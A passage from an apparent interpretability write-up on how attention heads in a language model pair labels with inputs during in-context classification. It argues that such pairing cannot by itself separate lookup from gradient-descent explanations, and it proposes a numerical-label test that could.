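Other parts of the circuit have no equivalent in the regression constructions. Unless some label has occurred twice, the readers are mostly inactive and attend to the first token of the prompt instead. The model gave the right label about 20 percent of the time with one example per class, compared with 96 percent with six. A regression method would use even a single pair. Gao and Gao trained small transformers on a similar task and found this behaviour only when the training data made labels that never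 repeat unreliable. About two dozen further heads counteract a bias towards the most recent label, and removing them raised the margin by 1.39.

The circuit's effect also competes with the effect of the labels' ordinary meanings. When the labels were "animal" and "food" instead of invented words, roughly half of the margin depended on the examples and half on those meanings. The half that depended on the meanings came mostly from outside the circuit.

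### Why pairing is not evidence of gradient descent

Gao and Gao found no step that resembles a gradient update and describe the process as retrieval. The attention patterns of the heads that attend most selectively to matching labels support this. With two classes, these heads put 60 to 80 percent of their attention on labels of the matching class and most of the rest on the first token, so labels of the other class contribute little. Gradient descent would also use those labels, with negative weights.

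But both explanations lead to the same answers on this task. If the classes are written as $+1$ and $-1$, a straight line fitted to the labels by least squares, with a constant term, passes through the average label of each class. Its prediction is therefore the average label of the query's class, which is also what a lookup gives if it averages all matching labels. So we cannot tell from a model's answers whether it fits the line by many gradient steps or finds the matching labels directly.

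Lookup, a single gradient step and a complete least-squares fit all need each label paired with its input, so pairing at label tokens does not show that a language model performs gradient descent. Evidence for any one of these methods has to come from the layers that use the pairs, on tasks where the methods give different predictions.

Labels on a numerical scale would provide such a task. If the examples pair 1 with 10 and 2 with 20, a lookup cannot return more than 20 for the input 5, while a linear fit gives 50. A language model might also answer 50 because it recognises multiplication by ten, so the task would need a rule that the model could not have learned in training. Swapping the stored inputs at the label tokens, as Gao and Gao did with classes, would then show whether the model's answer changes as a linear fit's would.
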